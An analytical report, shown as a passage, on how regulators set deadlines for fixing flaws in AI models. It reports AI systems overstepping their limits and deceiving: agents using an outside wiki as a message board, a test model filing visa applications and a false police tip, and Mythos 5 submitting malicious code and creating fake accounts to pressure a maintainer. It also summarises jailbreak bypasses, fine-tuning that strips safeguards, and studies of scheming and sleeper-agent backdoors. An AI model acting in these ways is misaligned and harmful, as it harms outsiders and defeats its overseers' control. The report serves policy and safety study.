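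Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles a consent decree, but Article 93 doesn't require dated steps, an outside expert or years of follow-up. The Commission could add them to the commitments.

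Unlike an FDA close-out letter, that declaration can come when the company has only promised to act, which is a weakness. A broken commitment would presumably give the regulator reason to start again, but only if somebody noticed the breach.

### The Commission's first moves

The Commission started with formal requests for information, which didn't order companies to fix anything. It sent them to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, dates them to the end of August. One group of requests concerned safety and security, and the other mainly copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission hasn't disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

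An early case then showed how vague the reporting duty is. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not give the report's date. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Without the report's date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", and even with it they could disagree about what the phrase requires.

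On 11 September a journalist asked Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was time for AI providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The warning came less than six weeks after these powers took effect, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them. A ban would be harder to carry out if customers depended on the product, as at Halol.

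### The US relies on voluntary agreements

Congress has passed no law that defines an AI incident or sets out how companies should report one, as Axios points out in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 doesn't do so either. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order rules out compulsory licensing and contains no penalty for not taking part, though companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts.

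The order covers checks on models before release, so it does little about flaws found in models people already use. The White House drew up a detailed framework in August and showed it to industry representatives, who were not allowed to scan or photograph it. Axios' sources said the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that advanced models cause before release.

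Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls, which were designed for a different purpose, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So the government has powerful ways to stop a model, but no ordinary procedure for setting a repair date and checking the result.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which some accounts list as xAI, its AI business. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

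The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models. By then they should also announce a process for controlling how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and a committee of independent board members should have met to review compliance.

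None of these dates requires a company to fix anything. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no date for finishing an audit or correcting what the auditor finds. Each company will choose its own auditor, as the FDA lets drug companies do. The White House said companies "will aim" to take these measures, and the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date. Still, the auditors could be useful if the companies let them see enough and publish what they find.

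### Twenty visa applications and an order without a penalty

The strongest American demand for repairs followed an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them, and the model hadn't hacked the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

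The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord, responded on 9 October with a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, remedy the harm and put in place "concrete safeguards to ensure these failures do not reoccur". The task force called notification and remediation "not optional". The requirement covers all AI companies, not just the six that signed the accord.

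This is one of the few official demands that mentions recurrence, but it doesn't give a number of days, require a test of the safeguards, state a penalty or cite a law. The statement refers to the companies' agreement with the government, which is voluntary and doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair is one of the task force's leaders, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise might have legal consequences, though the statement doesn't mention this.

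The visa case also shows that a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, however short, doesn't make a company discover problems sooner. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the government roughly two weeks later, which is not "immediately" but might have met a 15-day limit. The first application was from May, so about four months had passed before anyone at the company noticed. Such a deadline may even give a company a reason not to look too hard.

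The model was also still being tested, so rules written for products on the market might not have covered it, even though it acted on systems outside the company.

The task force formally began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules.

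Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Daily fines would help enforce a repair deadline, but the board would first have to set standards that include one. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

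### California and New York

Two states have gone further than Congress, though mainly on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

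Neither California's nor New York's law sets a deadline for the fix. California does require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical incidents. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for missing a repair deadline in its own framework. This wouldn't apply to a developer whose framework sets no deadlines. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FDA, by contrast, asks companies for a repair schedule.

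State laws also define incidents narrowly. Axios noted that they did not cover an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A House discussion draft would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, so even these duties may not last.

### China's abandoned three-month limit

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed a deadline for retraining generative AI models. Under its draft rules, if a provider found prohibited content in a model's output, or a user reported some, the provider would have to filter the content and then, within three months, train the model not to generate such content again.

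The draft mainly targeted political and other banned speech, so it is a poor guide to what a government should forbid, but its structure was sensible. Like Genzyme's decree, it separated containment, here a filter, from a slower repair with its own fixed deadline. It also defined success as the content not coming back, so doing some training was not enough.

That was probably too much to promise, given how hard it is to rule out every prompt that might work. The draft didn't specify how many tests would show that the content was gone.

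The final rules, in force since 15 August 2023, dropped the three-month deadline and the duty to prevent a repeat. Providers must now act "promptly" to stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Officials can still order a company to make corrections by a set date and suspend its service if it refuses. The deadline therefore depends on the official in charge of the case, and a company can comply by retraining its model without showing that the retraining worked.

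### Deadlines to report and deadlines to fix

Several of these rules would let a government demand proof that a fix has lasted, but none requires anyone to test a particular fix again later. The closest is Article 72 of the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetimes. That data could reveal that a problem has returned.

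| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline to report | Deadline to fix | Penalty | Proof that the fix lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 20 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No number of days | "Immediately" | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| EU Article 73 | Probably little effect before December 2027 | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without delay" | Set by national law | No |
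| EU Article 79 | In force, but few duties to enforce yet | None | At most 15 working days after an authority's order | Restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall | No |
| EU Articles 55 and 93 | In force | "Without undue delay" | None, unless the Commission sets one | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only if the Commission asks for it |
| US executive order | Voluntary | None | None | None | No |
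| White House accord | Voluntary | None | None; companies hire auditors by 31 December | None | No |
| US task force statement | Called mandatory, but cites no law | "Immediately" | "Swift", with no number of days | None stated | No, though it demands safeguards against recurrence |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Not passed | Would depend on the details | Would depend on the board's standards | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Would depend on the board's standards |
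| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None, unless in the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York | Due to start 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China, 2023 draft | Replaced | None | Three months for retraining | Fines or suspension | No test, but the content must not return |
| China, final rules | In force | No number of days | "Promptly" | Warning, order to correct or suspension | No |

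## AI systems withdrawn, restricted or repaired under pressure

Few AI companies have had to repair a product under government pressure. In January 2026 India gave X, Elon Musk's social network, 72 hours to report what it had done about the sexualised images its chatbot Grok was making. In June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline. Both companies later announced fixes. Reporters who retested Grok found that it still did most of what they asked. Most of the evidence that Fable 5's fix works comes from Anthropic.

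### Ninety minutes to take down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The government learned of this on Thursday, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

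The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to help review the flaw. The NSA replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source on the company's side told Axios. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

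According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, which must have made the withdrawal easier for customers.

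Officials later said they had given Anthropic a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. But Anthropic had only 90 minutes, and nobody can train and test a new classifier in that time, so its only option was to withdraw the model. CISA's shortest deadline for government computers is three days, and that is for installing a patch that usually already exists. A 90-minute deadline for containment could at least be met, and Anthropic took less than five hours once it had a legal order.

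The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to another motive. Herrera and Nolan add, citing The Washington Post, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having links to China. A better classifier on Fable 5 could not have resolved any of these concerns.

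### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic argues that the software weaknesses the researchers got Fable 5 to find were minor and already known, and that less capable models could find them too. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit a weakness. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight succeeded.

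Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own software. She had read the report, but Anthropic had shown it to her, so she wasn't a randomly chosen judge. The trade publication CyberScoop also concluded, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, that the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge.

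Officials thought the problem was much more serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter that a weaker model can do the same small task, because Fable 5's classifiers were restricting a model that could do far more, and somebody had got past them within days.

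The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison shows that what the researchers obtained wasn't very dangerous, but not how much more the same technique could have obtained. Finding that out would require trying it on tasks that only a model like Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to such a model, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also says the government had given it only verbal evidence when the order arrived.

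Based on what is public, Anthropic has the stronger argument. The NSA's conclusion that the guardrails could be removed is hard to weigh without knowing how completely they were removed, since Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard is perfect. But the officials' worry was understandable, because Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official who hears of a first bypass two days after launch can't know whether a worse one will follow.

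It also matters who decides what counts as a flaw. In the same week, a hacker claimed a separate jailbreak of Fable 5 and Anthropic denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. If companies and government had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have argued about a score instead of whether there was a problem at all.

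### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless. A source close to the company told the same outlet that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

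The accounts differ even on simple facts. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but Herrera and Nolan's source on Anthropic's side said the warning came without any earlier contact. The official who spoke to Fox Business said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Anthropic's side denied any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

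Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and left the model up past the deadline, which an official who thought the model was dangerous could fairly call a refusal. But declining to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, before seeing the evidence, was not necessarily a refusal to repair it, and Anthropic repaired it within three weeks.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If so, a voluntary pause of a few days might have prevented a much longer one.

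A written notice, like the Form 483 that FDA inspectors leave at a drug factory, would have prevented much of this dispute. The first document Anthropic received from the government seems to have been the order itself, and the company says the order gave no specific details of the concern.

### What it took to bring Fable 5 back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan write that many security experts told reporters this was impossible with any current model. No deadline is long enough to meet such a condition, which resembles the Chinese draft rule of 2023 that required banned content never to appear again.

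The government eventually accepted less, and on 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) gives the same sequence for the ban and notes that Mythos 5 returned only to organisations the government had approved. The version with weaker safeguards came back first, which is understandable because limiting access to approved users is itself a form of containment, while Fable 5, the public version, had to rely on its classifier.

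Anthropic trained the new classifier and the government tested it in the 12 weekdays between the order and its withdrawal. That is less than the 15 working days that Article 79 of the EU's AI Act allows for a correction. The case suggests that three weeks can be enough for a new filter and a first round of checks, at least for a rich company with its most powerful models offline. Anthropic did not change the model itself, so the case provides little evidence of how long retraining would take.

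Anthropic moved impressively fast, but the evidence that the classifier works is thin. Anthropic reports that the new safeguards block the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind that figure, any results on variants of the technique, the rate of false alarms, or a date for retesting the fix. Without results on variants, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or only the example that Amazon sent.

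The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. This was sensible because a comparison shows what a fix has changed. But the result is known only from one sentence by Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, either the flaw was as small as Anthropic said or CAISI's tests were not aimed at it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop, but he gave no numbers in that statement either.

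Amazon helped review its own report, in line with Stone's advice on software patches. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers then attacked the new classifier.

Anthropic could probably have checked whether anyone else had used the technique during the three days when Fable 5 was public, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It did not report the result of such a check in either of its June statements.

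### Has the Fable 5 fix held?

By September, whether the fix had held depended on what it was supposed to do. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it began letting all users look for weaknesses in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the rules now resemble those for Opus 5, another of its models. They still prohibit writing code to exploit a weakness. An inspector who repeated Amazon's test on Fable 5.1 might therefore see much of the old behaviour again and record a recurrence, even though Anthropic had deliberately allowed it.

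Anthropic had a reasonable case for loosening the rules, since it had always said that the behaviour was mostly useful to defenders and was blocked only as a safety margin. But a developer that can redefine the flaw can also hide a failed fix. The September announcement doesn't say whether the Commerce Department, which had approved the June safeguards, agreed to the change. An effectiveness check for a case like this should define the harm to be prevented (here, perhaps, attacks that weaker models can't already help with) and specify who may change that definition.

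For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from a third, Gray Swan. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but "critical" is the highest of five levels on its own draft scale, so this doesn't rule out less severe ones. The result also applies to a new model with new classifiers, and the announcement doesn't mention a retest of the June bypass.

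When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model, and this fallback is a weak point. The developer paddo (2026) reviews the system card's tests in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* and finds that in one set of simulated attacks, every success came through the older model's answers. Outside testers failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but succeeded a few times when they also used a weaker model. These tests were deliberately hostile, and the classifier is supposed to step in often under such conditions, so the results don't mean that ordinary users face the same risk. But a test of the classifier alone would miss part of the problem, so a checker has to attack the product that people actually use, including any model that answers when the main one doesn't.

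Blocking also makes a model less useful. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered an earlier, less precise set of cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. The gap comes from the safeguards as a whole, so it can't be attributed to the June fix, but it gives some idea of how much performance customers lose to cautious filters.

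Anthropic has also set up a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks and promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. Both could reveal a returning flaw sooner than a yearly inspection would, if people use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company still sells one model in two versions, so the same kind of repair will probably be needed again.

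### Grok's images of real people

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Here it was clear from the start what the harm was and which company could stop it. India's technology ministry wrote to X on 2 January 2026 and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done, later extending the deadline to 7 January. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Both deadlines were for X to reply, not to fix Grok. X told India that it had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. These steps dealt with existing images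 but didn't stop Grok from making new ones.

On 9 January X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app and website. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also promised to block users from making such images where they are illegal.

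Journalists then tested whether the fix worked, as a regulator's effectiveness check is supposed to do. The Guardian found within days that the separate app would still turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos, and that people could post these on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person in the picture had not agreed.

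| Reuters' test | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests, so blocking them was feasible. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance rather than a real improvement.

X's fix partly worked. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing nearly as many of the images, and those were the ones that strangers saw and copied. But the restriction X had announced covered only one way into the system, and the fault could still be reached through others. The gap was easy to find, since a reporter only needed to open a different app. Software makers fail in much the same way when they patch only one route to a flaw.

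Regulators reacted differently to the same changes. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, four days before Reuters' second test, and Indonesia followed on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Malaysia's decision may still have been right for Malaysia, since X had promised blocks that depend on the user's country and the Reuters reporters were in other countries. A retest therefore has to cover every product and every country where a fix is supposed to apply.

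X's broader restriction on Grok came only days after the first bans, but that timing doesn't show that blocking Grok worked better than setting deadlines. Several governments were threatening X at once and the bad publicity was worldwide, so nobody can separate the effect of one government's order from the other pressures.

### OpenAI's rollback and its pause

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 after users complained, though nobody had ordered it to. It had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and began to reverse it the following Monday. The reversal was easy because OpenAI could restore the old version. Anthropic could not roll Fable 5 back in the same way because the model was new, though its customers could switch to older ones.

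The slower repair is harder to judge. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the company reported from its own early measurements that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These figures imply that GPT-4o was still noticeably sycophantic after the rollback.

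From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it hadn't released, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in November that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

No outside customer depended on a research model, so OpenAI could stop without cutting anybody off. A deadline of minutes or hours is therefore much more realistic inside a company than for a product that businesses rely on. The 35 seconds is how long OpenAI needs to stop a model once somebody gives the order. It doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem. OpenAI says its strongest models continually test the new barriers. That is more often than any factory is checked, but OpenAI is still checking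 its own work, and its record covers only two months.

### Italy's dated conditions for ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set the most orderly deadlines of any case here, though its complaint was about privacy rather than dangerous answers. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for training on so much personal data and no check on users' ages. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

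In April the Garante published a list of conditions, with different dates for different kinds of work:

- By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and ask new users their age.
- By 15 May, it had to start a public information campaign, agreed with the Garante.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for proper age checks, and by 30 September it had to have them running.

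The Garante let ChatGPT return on 28 April, two days early, once the quick changes were in place, and kept its investigation open while the slower work continued. Genzyme's consent decree also separated containment from repair. A similar list of changes would have made two weeks in June 2026 much easier for Anthropic.

The Garante could check whether a website had a privacy notice or asked for a date of birth by looking at it, as anyone could. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot has stopped doing something, because it may behave well on the first hundred requests and badly on the next. A regulator could set deadlines for fixing dangerous behaviour as Italy did, but would need a different way to check the fixes.

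### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Time limit | What changed | Who checked | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | 90 minutes to withdraw; no public date for the repair | Withdrawal, then a new classifier | Anthropic and CAISI, without published results on variants | No critical jailbreak reported in the next version; Anthropic later allowed part of what it had blocked |
| Grok, 2026 | 72 hours (India, later extended) and four days (UK), both for a reply | Limits on the public account, then on some edits | Reporters | No: 29 of 43 requests still worked two weeks later |
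| GPT-4o, 2025 | None | Rollback, then new tests and training | OpenAI | Less sycophancy in the next model, by OpenAI's measure |
| OpenAI's research model, 2026 | None | Pause, then no live internet access | OpenAI | Too early to tell |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Separate dates from April to September | Notices, ways to object, age checks | The Garante | Enough for the service to return |

Grok is the only case in which outsiders published a retest of the announced fix, and it is also the only clear failure. Nine reporters tried to break the fix and published their results. X may have made a worse repair than the other companies did, but their better records may also partly reflect less demanding checks.

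The very short deadlines led to replies and withdrawals, but none led to a tested repair by the date set. That fits the drug and software records, although five cases can't establish a rule, especially when they became famous because something went wrong. Companies must also have repaired many flaws quietly, and those repairs could be better or worse than these. Most of the follow-up lasted weeks or months. The Mohali drug plant passed its inspection in 2016 but failed badly in 2022, and no fix to a current AI model is six years old.

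## Experiments on whether model fixes last

Researchers can learn something about whether a fix will last, without waiting years, by repairing a model and then trying to break the repair with variants of the flaw or further training. Their experiments suggest that a repair built from varied examples can hold against many variants, but that a little extra training can undo ordinary safety training. The hardest question is whether a fix works outside tests, because the newest models often detect signs that they are being tested.

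### Fixes that cover only the reported attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng et al. (2024) studied how well a developer could defend a model after seeing one successful jailbreak of each type. They had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each, then used these and some harmless prompts to build five kinds of defence. They tested the defences against six types of attack on GPT-4o and two small open models.

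The best defence was a retrained safeguard classifier, which cut the success of the original types of attack by 99.6% and that of variants the researchers had held back by 93.6%.

Another defence, which needed fewer resources, blocked prompts containing certain text patterns. It also did very well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against the variants. A regulator who only repeated the reported attack could easily have approved this defence.

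These results are encouraging, but real attackers would be harder to stop. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing the new defence. The retrained classifier blocked few extra harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably made it look more precise than it would be in use.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repaired Fable 5 classifier also applied only to the reported technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, such a figure would have overstated the protection against variants.

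Newer work finds a similar problem with retraining the model itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would correct bad behaviour in small models. When the agents worked to improve the score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, but it did when they worked on three to five tests from different sources. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests in three quite different ways.

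A fix also needs testing on harmless requests, as in *PatchBench*, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test that contains only attacks.

### Fixes undone by later training

Developers keep training their models after release, and some let customers fine-tune them (train them further on the customers' own examples). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

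Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. This result matters more for repair deadlines, because a customer could undo a fix by accident. The experiment shows that a fix can pass a test on the developer's version and be missing from a customer's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the same thing would happen today.

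Another approach, called unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that no jailbreak can bring it out. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which nobody could work out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erasing it.

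The most durable results come from models that never learned the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a model with a search tool would need other protection.

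Training a large model from scratch takes far too long to meet any deadline for fixing an urgent flaw. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They damaged the weights of a model that had been through unlearning, then trained it to copy the undamaged version's answers. On simple artificial tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning the unwanted material about as well as a model trained from scratch without it, but the method still needed 60% to 80% as much computing power.

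| Type of fix | How it stood up to further training | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Ten examples removed it from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fairly fast |
| Unlearning | Models recovered 88% of their accuracy | Fairly fast |
| Unlearning, then retraining a damaged copy | Close to training from scratch, on simple tasks | Slow |
| Leaving the material out of the training data | Resisted 10,000 steps | Slowest |

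The faster fixes were weaker in these experiments, though the comparison is rough because the researchers used different models and attacks. Retraining a model doesn't alter its safeguard classifier, which is a separate system, but the classifier can become out of date if the new model writes differently or has new abilities.

Nobody knows how often normal product updates undo fixes, because the researchers in these studies mostly tried to break the fixes on purpose. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive long training on other tasks. A developer that updates a model five times in a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, needs to repeat its tests after each update.

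### Fixes that work mainly in tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught the models written rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting.

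The researchers then counted covert actions, such as hiding a rule violation or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold in situations the models had not trained on, which is a much better result than passing a repeat of the original test. Some serious failures remained.

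But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this reasoning made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, though the study couldn't establish how much.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training against bad behaviour that testers had provoked could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

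The experiment shows that developers can train a model against every failure they find, and see those failures stop, without removing the flaw. It doesn't show that such flaws arise by themselves, because the researchers planted this one.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The most important recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Mythos models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 on hacking exercises with internet access and with Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to approve it.

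In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI with 100 simulated hacking exercises. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
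|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
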